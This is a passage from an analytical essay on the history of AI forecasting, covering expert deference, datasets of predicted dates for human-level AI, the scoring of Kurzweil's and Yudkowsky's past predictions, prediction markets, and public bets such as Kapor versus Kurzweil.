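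The panel's opinion deserved more weight than the silence of individual professors, because its members had met to discuss the question. They also understood the limits of existing programs far better than most enthusiasts did. But Horvitz and Selman published only a short summary, with little of the reasoning behind the panel's scepticism, so outsiders could hardly check the conclusion. AI researchers also had an interest in reassuring the public about their work. Some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was, which suggests they did not think the question was settled.

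Chalmers, already famous for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Summit and published a long paper on the Singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He observed that academics had largely left the subject to internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute. I. J. Good had been an eminent academic, yet few of his colleagues took up his 1965 argument. Chalmers suspected that academics resisted the idea because it seemed speculative, and he thought their resistance was a shame.

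If a subject carries a stigma, experts' silence is weaker evidence that they reject it. A young researcher who privately took the Singularity seriously might have said nothing for fear of looking foolish to potential employers. Someone with Chalmers's reputation risked less by speaking up. His paper also set out the argument in numbered premises, so other philosophers could say which one they rejected, and the journal published a large set of replies in 2012.

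In 2013, the academic publisher Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Amnon Eden and three colleagues. It included a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon on the evidence for an intelligence explosion, with a critical response by Hanson. Another chapter, by the physicist Theodore Modis, was called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". Some contributors contradicted one another, so the editors were not vouching for every conclusion. Academic publication shows that editors or reviewers thought an argument worth discussing, and it gives critics a fixed text to respond to. Karnofsky, for example, criticised Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent.

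### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now saw the risks from AI very differently. By then he was leading the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. He described the change at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

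In 2012 he had assumed that any very important topic would have a community of experts. He thought that if AI experts did not support the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that these were about tools and agents.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions, or avoided discussing them for fear of seeming unserious. They did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. The reaction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised him even more. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, but clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead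 it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use his argument about tools, and he found the criticisms he saw unconvincing. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

He concluded that no academic field specialized in the risks of advanced AI. The question was both technical and social, did not belong to any branch of computer science, and did not bear on any immediate practical problem. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

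An example with invented numbers shows why his original inference failed. Suppose that experts who study an argument publicly endorse it 40 per cent of the time if it is sound and 5 per cent of the time if it is unsound. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in the argument's favour. Silence has a ratio of 60 to 95, or about 0.63, so it counts slightly against the argument. If ten experts study the argument independently and all stay silent, the odds that it is sound fall about a hundredfold.

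Now suppose that only one expert in ten has studied the argument and that the others would stay silent whatever its merits. Each expert will then be silent 96 per cent of the time if the argument is sound and 99.5 per cent of the time if it is not. Ten silent experts reduce the odds that the argument is sound by only about 30 per cent. Before treating silence as rejection, people therefore need to find out whether the experts have studied the argument. Karnofsky could have begun in 2012 by asking a few dozen AI researchers what was wrong with the argument.

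His change of mind does not prove that the Institute was right about the danger. Like Tallinn, he had looked for good counterarguments and judged for himself that there were none. He also gave weight to the opinions of Russell and other well-known people, so he still treated standing as evidence, though it now supported concern about the danger. In Open Philanthropy's longer document, he says he planned to give more weight to arguments taken seriously by relevant people in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible. Many of its members had joined partly because they already cared about such risks, so their agreement was not independent evidence. He shared a house with a well-connected member of the movement, but thought his changing social circle was only a minor influence.

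He stood by some of his criticism of the Institute as it was in 2012, but thought MIRI had since improved its operations and dealt with some of his complaints. He wrote that he was still unwilling to bet on strange ideas he had not investigated much, but that he would now spend more time investigating them.

The success of *Superintelligence* also gives Sinick's complaint some support. Bostrom, an Oxford professor, persuaded many people with arguments much like those the Institute had been making for years. But he also wrote more carefully than the Institute had, and neural networks had made AI look much more powerful in the two years before his book came out. His success therefore does not show how much difference his Oxford position made.

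### Endorsements on many sides

In 2011 the Singularity Institute's biggest endorsements came from Thiel and Tallinn. Warnings about AI now have far more endorsements than most readers could examine. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four leaders of Anthropic among the statement's signers, including Dario Amodei, who doubted the Singularity Institute's whole approach in 2011.

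Such a signature shows that a company's leaders publicly acknowledge the danger, but not that the company manages it well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers tried to judge how well companies manage it, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not to Anthropic. This does not show that Anthropic is safe enough for the public, because a company can do better than its worst rivals and still be dangerous.

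Anthropic's leaders and their critics can both point to prominent people, and in 2023 Anthropic's leaders signed a warning from the organisation that now criticises them. Comparing the two sides' prizes cannot settle the dispute. Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reasoning about probability and causes. His views on what AI systems can infer therefore deserve attention, but he is much less of an authority on how a particular company manages risk. The charge about the dropped commitments hardly depends on his standing, because anyone can compare Anthropic's old policy with its new one.

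When people who usually disagree sign a joint statement, their agreement can be strong evidence, since they are unlikely to share the same bias. But they may sign for different reasons, in which case their signatures support different arguments. If a statement calls for stricter rules, for example, one signer may fear the technology, while another may hope the rules will hold back a competitor.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a public statement signed by employees of leading AI companies. A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 signatures, including 533 (47 per cent) from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The signers know things about AI development that outsiders do not, but colleagues influence one another, and most have a financial stake in their employer. The public cannot look up the work or experience of the 267 who signed anonymously. Like most such lists, it does not show how many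 people declined to sign. Only 70 signers left a public comment, so for most of the others readers have at most a name and a job title, and not their reasons for signing.

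## The record of past forecasts

Few people who sign public statements about AI explain their reasons, but readers can sometimes find out how often a signer has been right before. A track record, which is a person's or group's past predictions scored against what happened, lets people judge a forecaster without understanding the subject. A farmer who knows no meteorology can check whether it rained on about 70 of the 100 days when a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. If it did, the forecaster is well calibrated, which means events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply.

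Nobody can build a track record by predicting human-level AI. A weather forecaster gets a result every day, but someone who predicted in 1995 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 has to wait thirty-five years for one. Researchers have therefore looked for suspicious patterns in large collections of predicted dates, and scored the smaller predictions that a few well-known forecasters made along the way.

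### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The Singularity Institute commissioned a large collection of past predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the 95 that predicted when a machine would have roughly human abilities. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, and Sotala at the Singularity Institute.

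Forecasters had expressed themselves in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year by these rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
- If the entry reported the opinions of several experts, he took the middle one.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superhuman AI, he used it unchanged.

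These rules can produce a date that the forecaster never gave. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example, becomes 2017. Armstrong also had to decide what people meant by phrases such as "within thirty years". Someone who wrote this in 1993 might have meant a range from 1993 to 2023, with its midpoint in 2008, or a deadline of 2023.

Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by fifty years, and seven gave dates after 2100. Most of them must be wrong by many years, because human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. The forecasts could still be informative as a group, according to *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) by AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. People who guess the number of sweets in a jar are often badly wrong individually, but their average can be close if they don't all make the same mistake.

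Armstrong and Sotala had expected the dates to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly, learn the result quickly and can break the problem into parts. AI forecasters get almost no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", a large amount of fairly routine work, from insight. Managers can estimate roughly when a team will finish a video game, though they tend to be optimistic. But mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, because nobody knew what ideas a proof would need.

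Many AI forecasters assumed that steady work would be enough to reach human-level AI. They worked out when computers would match the brain's processing power and expected human-level AI at about that time. This method works only if researchers need no new insights, or if the insights are sure to come by then, and forecasters often gave no argument for either assumption.

The best-known pattern in the data is that predictions cluster about twenty years ahead. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This fits Charles Platt's jibe that machine intelligence is always about the same distance away. One explanation is that such a date benefits the forecaster, because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong before retirement.

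However, an honest forecaster could also keep predicting an even chance of human-level AI within twenty years. Suppose the chance of someone building it is about 3.4 per cent every year. The chance of it happening in the next twenty years is then about 50 per cent, however many years have passed without it. A forecaster who gave that estimate in 1970, 1990 and 2010 would have been reasonable each time. This reasoning doesn't excuse someone who announced in 1970 that AI would certainly exist by 1990.

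### The misread column

The 2012 paper found that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts. Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 34 per cent put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39 per cent of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

In 2016 Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, showed that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake. The public data had no column recording who was an expert, but it had one called "expert authority", which described how people had arrived at their predictions. This label seems to have covered predictions by experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons, and by non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Exactly 62 predictions had the label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the paper's experts and non-experts. Sotala thought Grace's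 explanation must be right, and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

Because of the mix-up, Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, did not. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and two others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions but not on others. Given this overlap, it is not surprising that the two groups made similar forecasts.

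Armstrong then grouped the forecasters by occupation and compared their predictions. One group was researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim to build a machine with the broad abilities of a person. The table gives his figures alongside the median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a version of the collection with duplicates and other doubtful entries removed.

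| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differed a lot, but the medians for futurists and for others come from only six predictions each. The differences also don't show which group's dates are most accurate. AGI researchers may expect success sooner because they understand the problem better, or because people who expect success soon are more likely to take up the work.

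The paper contained another mistake. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole collection, and suspected that recent forecasts suffered from the same errors. But short-range forecasts fail sooner than long-range ones, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. If there is still no AI at the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed: all three ten-year forecasts, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. So if the failures look like the whole collection, people's forecasting habits have probably changed.

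AI Impacts found that people writing before 2000 and people writing after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. Six public predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, and all of them put AI less than thirty years away.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Some critics suspected that people choose dates that would let them escape death. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers. Each of them expected it around the time they would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, which holds that people tend to predict a wonderful technology for just before their own death. According to Kelly, nobody had kept Maes's data.

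Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Twelve (22 per cent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over fifty years, 20 per cent would fall within a given ten-year window, so there is little sign that forecasters were choosing dates near the end of their lives.

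AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a different test with the same result. If everyone predicted AI for their own eightieth birthday, a thirty-year-old would put it fifty years away and a sixty-year-old twenty, so age and predicted waiting time would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

The law may still hold for uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI could. The tests also don't cover other kinds of wishful thinking, such as a researcher's hope that a project will succeed before the grant runs out. But they weaken the common charge that people choose their forecast dates for AI because they are afraid of dying.

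### Why published dates come early

A collection of published forecasts leaves out people who never published their views. This matters because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. They think the subject is urgent, and publishers prefer a startling book to one arguing that little will happen for a century.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 expect human-level AI soon. Half of these 20 publish a date, but only 5 per cent of the other 80 do, so 10 of the 14 published dates are soon. Even if every researcher is honest, someone who reads all the dates would think that 71 per cent of the field expected AI soon, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

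The way people record forecasts can make this worse. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a machine would pass as human by 2029. The original collection counted this as a prediction by Kurzweil, who said yes, but not by Kapor, who said no. The page also gives a hypothetical in which ten authors write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it, and the other five may not mention it.

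A poll avoids much of this bias because it also reaches people with unexciting views. In 1972, the year the Science Research Council asked Lighthill to review AI, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a poll, and Donald Michie, a pioneer of British AI, published the results. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost all the participants thought human-level AI was at least twenty years away, and they were split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs considered it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

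The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was a longer wait than in almost any survey since, although early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. The poll offered few options and apparently none between twenty and fifty years, so some people who would have said thirty-five may have chosen fifty. Even so, it suggests much less optimism than the letters Lighthill quoted, which described hopes for the 1980s.

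Nobody had built human-level AI by 2022, so the median forecast in Michie's poll was too early, though still far better than the letters. The poll also covered more than sixty people, while the cleaned collection has only six public predictions from before 1980. The original collection had reduced some large surveys, including Michie's, to single entries, so each survey counted no more than one journalist's guess.

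The bias in later forecasts seems to be much smaller than in the example of the 100 researchers. AI researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 in public statements by similar people. But AGI researchers in the same interviews gave 2031, two years earlier than in public statements. AI Impacts estimates very roughly that public statements predict AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. Someone who knows only the published dates should therefore assume that the field expects AI a few years later than those dates, though the field may be wrong.

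### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil gave his critics an unusually good record to examine. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and a similar number for 2019. He based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns, under which information technology becomes exponentially cheaper and more powerful. People deciding whether to believe his predictions for 2029 could check how his earlier ones had turned out.

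In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought was fair because the book made predictions for decades. Adding the first two categories gave him a score of 86 per cent.

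Armstrong wanted a score from people with less at stake. Eighteen people volunteered and nine completed some ratings. A companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil* sets out the method in detail. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a different random order, so that nobody could rate only the interesting ones. Volunteers chose from five ratings: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. They allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but were told not to give him the benefit of the doubt when his wording was vague. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected.

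According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), 42 per cent of the nine volunteers' 531 ratings were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A separate group, working through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Even if every undecided rating had counted in Kurzweil's favour, only 54 per cent of the first group's ratings would have been favourable.

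The gap comes partly from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil counted his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carried phones in shirt pockets and pinned small music players to blouses. A reader in 1999 would more likely have imagined a computer sewn into a jacket. Kurzweil had a better case when he objected that some critics listed his few clear failures and ignored the many predictions that came true. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found it difficult to score his predictions.

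Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 per cent accuracy was much better than chance for predictions this specific. Readers asked what chance would be, and nobody had a good answer. Kurzweil had predicted that there would be intelligent roads for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer rated the first prediction false and the second true, so a forecaster could score 50 per cent by pairing every bold claim with a safe one.

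The remedy is to compare forecasters who faced the same questions. One reader remembered marking agreements and disagreements in the margins of Kurzweil's book in high school, and offered to look for the copy. Another suggested comparing Kurzweil with Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. In 1998 McMoneagle predicted that the average computer of 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory, which was far too low. This comparison would be informative mainly if Kurzweil did worse, since doing better than a psychic would not prove much.

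Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020 Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. About 24 per cent were true or weakly true, 10 per cent undecided and 65 per cent false or weakly false. Kurzweil's worst failures concerned virtual reality. For example, all the volunteers who rated his prediction about convincing artificial touch agreed that it was not widely available. Two failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, seemed to come true within months because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Counting them as true would have improved his score without showing that he understood the technology.

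A single percentage also does not show which subjects a forecaster is good at. One reader thought Kurzweil had expected too much of new hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that neural networks would be widely used, when many people would have dismissed the idea. Someone interested in AI should give that success more weight than his mistakes about jewellery. His self-assessment is a reason for caution too, because a forecaster who scores himself at 86 per cent when others score him at half that or less will learn too little from his mistakes.

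### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

People began to dispute Yudkowsky's record in 2022, after he wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could at best hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many newcomers were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who was clever and had thought about the risk for a long time.

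Garfinkel's clearest example was a forecast about nanotechnology. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected the technology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably lead to human extinction unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 he thought his small team would build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither forecast came true. The team also said its programming language, Flare, could solve problems that no other language realistically could, but later abandoned it.

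Other examples were less clear-cut. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement, with modest computing power, finding the key insights for an AI that would rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of a hundred billion billion in little more than a week. Progress in AI up to 2022 instead depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. This is evidence against the small-team scenario, and later progress has added to that evidence, but it does not rule out a sudden takeoff by a large company's machine, which some of Garfinkel's critics still expected.

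Garfinkel also thought that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky was treating arguments with serious gaps as nearly decisive. Yudkowsky recalled giving catastrophe about a 50 per cent chance at that time. Nobody can score this example yet, because the catastrophe could still happen, and someone who thinks the arguments were sound will not count the example as a mistake.

The post's main weakness was its choice of examples, which Garfinkel called "cherry-picked". A critic could collect 20 failures from a forecaster who got 90 per cent of 200 predictions right. Garfinkel later explained that the examples were the ones that had come to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. Garfinkel had first planned to argue that each one had guided a stage of Yudkowsky's career, but was not sure that claim could be defended. Garfinkel also admitted doing too little to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's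 long experience and original ideas, so the post did not properly support its conclusion about deference.

Defenders pointed out that Yudkowsky had long told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. One of them compared the nanotechnology forecast with a silly school essay. Most people escape criticism for the wild opinions they held at twenty because nobody wrote them down. Garfinkel had also not quoted Yudkowsky's warning that the forecast about his own AI was "only a guess" and depended on funding.

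A disowned prediction is still part of a forecaster's record, but a forecaster who has learned from it is less likely to repeat the mistake. Garfinkel could not find a place where Yudkowsky had explained what the nanotechnology episode taught him about forecasting disasters. The comparison with a school essay is also too generous, because Yudkowsky founded an institute and spent years working on the danger he wrote about. The early forecasts are therefore fair evidence of a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, which Garfinkel still believed Yudkowsky had, but weak evidence of how strong that tendency was twenty years later.

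One critic replied that Garfinkel had measured the wrong thing. The critic argued that original thinkers will make some bad predictions, and that many other people have avoided them only by never saying anything bold. The critic also thought that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had recognised the importance of AI risk long before most experts. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but did not think this made his probabilities unusually accurate.

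A forecaster can have valuable original ideas and still be overconfident. Suppose a geologist recommends twenty places to drill for oil, is 90 per cent sure of each, and finds oil at three. If everyone else has found none, an oil company should listen carefully to the geologist's next suggestion, but it should expect a success rate nearer 15 per cent than 90 per cent when setting its budget. Yudkowsky's originality was a good reason to study AI risk when few people did. Once many researchers were studying it, his originality was little help with the question people then needed to answer, which was whether the chance of catastrophe was closer to 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

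### Forecasts that were too slow

Yudkowsky's and Kurzweil's forecasts mostly failed because the events they predicted came late or not at all. Participants in a large 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 169 people between June and October of that year. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier scored questions. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

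By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than the two groups had expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The institute reports these results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

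The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49. One bad score proves little, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, but three surprises on separate subjects would be much more worrying.

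However, a better language model tends to do better on all three AI tests, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than three. They were also predicting test scores, and a person could underestimate how fast scores would rise but still be right about how soon AI would replace accountants. Still, the superforecasters misjudged AI despite their strong general records, which they had earned mostly on other subjects.

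The record also shows why a simple correction for hype can backfire. A reader who had learned from the history of AI to add twenty years to every forecast would have made the hopeful forecasts in the letters Lighthill surveyed more accurate, but would have made the 2022 tournament forecasts, which already underestimated the pace of progress, much less accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as, roughly, a system that can do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in office-type jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

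These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80 per cent. Combining the medians, a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 on that assumption becomes 40 per cent overall, and a 75 per cent chance by 2065 becomes 60 per cent. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Nobody will be able to score those forecasts fully for decades, but one of the panel's other predictions may already be out of date. The experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success on METR's tests by 2030. The extrapolation from METR's tests that Naam discussed was already well past eight hours in September 2026. If METR's measurements confirm this, the experts' date for the tests was more than three years too late. They may have been much less wrong about everyday work, for which Naam's estimate was far lower.

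## Bets on dated outcomes

Armstrong's volunteers and Kurzweil scored the same forecasts very differently, partly because nobody had settled in 1999 what would count as success. People who bet on a forecast have to settle this in advance by agreeing on a claim, a date and usually a judge. Because the loser pays, an offer to bet is also some evidence that speakers believe what they say. Some people in the Singularity debate thought anyone who sincerely believed a startling claim should be willing to bet on it.

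### Hanson's idea futures

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academia rewards people more for telling a good story than for being right. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, so researchers gain little if their unpopular ideas turn out to be true decades later. His example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take the theory seriously in the 1960s. Hanson suspected that some of Wegener's colleagues had found it plausible but thought that saying so would hurt their careers.

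His remedy was a betting market, and he pointed out that the idea was old. Around 1651, chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged the established doctors to divide 200 or 500 poor patients between them by lot. Each side would treat its half, and the side with fewer funerals would win 300 florins.

Hanson, in *Idea Futures*, an essay for the Extropians' magazine in the early 1990s, explained how a modern version would work:

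1. Someone writes a precise claim, such as "a person will land on Mars by 2020", and names a judge and a date for the verdict.
2. A bank takes a dollar and issues two coupons. One pays $1 if the claim is true, and the other pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank risks nothing.
3. People trade the coupons. If the "true" coupon costs 23 cents, anyone who thinks the claim has a better than 23 per cent chance expects to profit by buying it, and anyone who thinks the chance is lower expects to profit by selling.
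4. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Everyone else can read a price of 23 cents as the market's estimate of a 23 per cent chance.
5. On the agreed date the judge rules, and the bank pays whoever holds the winning coupons.

With such a market, Wegener could have offered to risk $1 to win $4, which is a fair bet if the theory has a 20 per cent chance of being right. Other geologists would have had to either accept that figure, which would have been a good reason to investigate the theory, or bet their own money against it to bring the price down.

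A rich opponent might try to distort the odds by betting heavily. Hanson dealt with this in a story about Pat, a student whose idea about detecting neutrinos annoys the local expert. Pat's university quietly bets enough of its own money to push the odds down to 2 per cent. The money attracts speculators, who hire graduate students to redo the calculations, and Pat eventually turns out to be right and makes $700,000. Other people can profit by correcting a badly wrong price, but they have to notice the mistake, have enough money to bet against it and be willing to wait (Pat's story spans more than fifteen years).

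Gambling laws were an obstacle to a real-money version, so the first public one used play money. A 1996 web page by Hanson, also called *Idea Futures*, reported that more than 1,500 people were betting on over 200 questions on the Foresight Exchange, a website started by Sean Morgan. The site let players add their own claims and had won a major international prize for websites in 1995. Hanson thought its odds were often too optimistic but did "pretty well considering", and he expected a real-money market to do much better.

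A claim about AI, such as Vinge's 1993 forecast, must be made precise before anyone can trade it. A coupon might pay $1 if superhuman intelligence exists by the end of 2030, but the judge would first have to know what counts as superhuman. Hanson could not get an agreed answer to that kind of question in 1998. In his story, Pat pays a judging group $100 just to check that a claim is precise enough to judge.

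### Kapor against Kurzweil

The best-known bet on AI is between Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. In *Bet 1* on the website Long Bets, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and with people and tries to identify the machine. The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

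*Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) gave the stake as $10,000, presumably each man's share. The article, published in *Wired*, launched Long Bets, which the writers Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly had set up to make public forecasters more accountable. Every bet had to last at least two years and be for at least $1,000 at even odds.

Turing left out many details, such as how long the conversation should last. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in after consulting Kapor. Three judges each interview one computer and three human "foils", people who take part for comparison. Each interview lasts two hours, so the judges spend 24 hours on interviews between them. The computer must then pass in two ways:

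- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, so that its median is 3. If the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer meets the second condition because it beats two of them. This rule is demanding because even a machine that nobody could tell from a person might come third or last by chance, and so fail.

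A committee of three settles the remaining details. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint someone else, and those two members pick a third with a middle position. Each session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass, so the committee may have to decide. The rules also exclude any judge or foil whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". Kurzweil was probably thinking of cheating and brain implants, but a strict reader could ask whether someone who uses a chatbot every day still qualifies.

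Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they know, so a machine that had learned from scanned books could not fool a clever judge. Kurzweil expected engineers to succeed largely by learning how the brain works and copying it. The chatbots of 2026 learned to converse mostly from text. If one of them wins the bet for Kurzweil, that will be strong evidence against Kapor's argument but little evidence for Kurzweil's view that engineers would succeed by copying the brain.

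The bet is still open in 2026. Only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can decide it, according to the terms of *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold. The test that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 therefore doesn't count. Its conversations also lasted only five minutes, as a trader pointed out in *AGI When?*. Forecasters nevertheless favour Kurzweil. By late 2025, 525 people had answered Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and together they gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance.

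Because the bet was at even odds, it doesn't show how confident the two men were. Kapor's side was a good bet for anyone who gave Kurzweil less than a 50 per cent chance of winning, whether 45 per cent or 1 per cent. Two people who put the chance at 60 and 95 per cent could not have bet against each other on Long Bets, since both would have wanted Kurzweil's side.

### Betting on the end of the world

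A pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction cannot collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that the optimist would pay first. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a disaster that killed billions.

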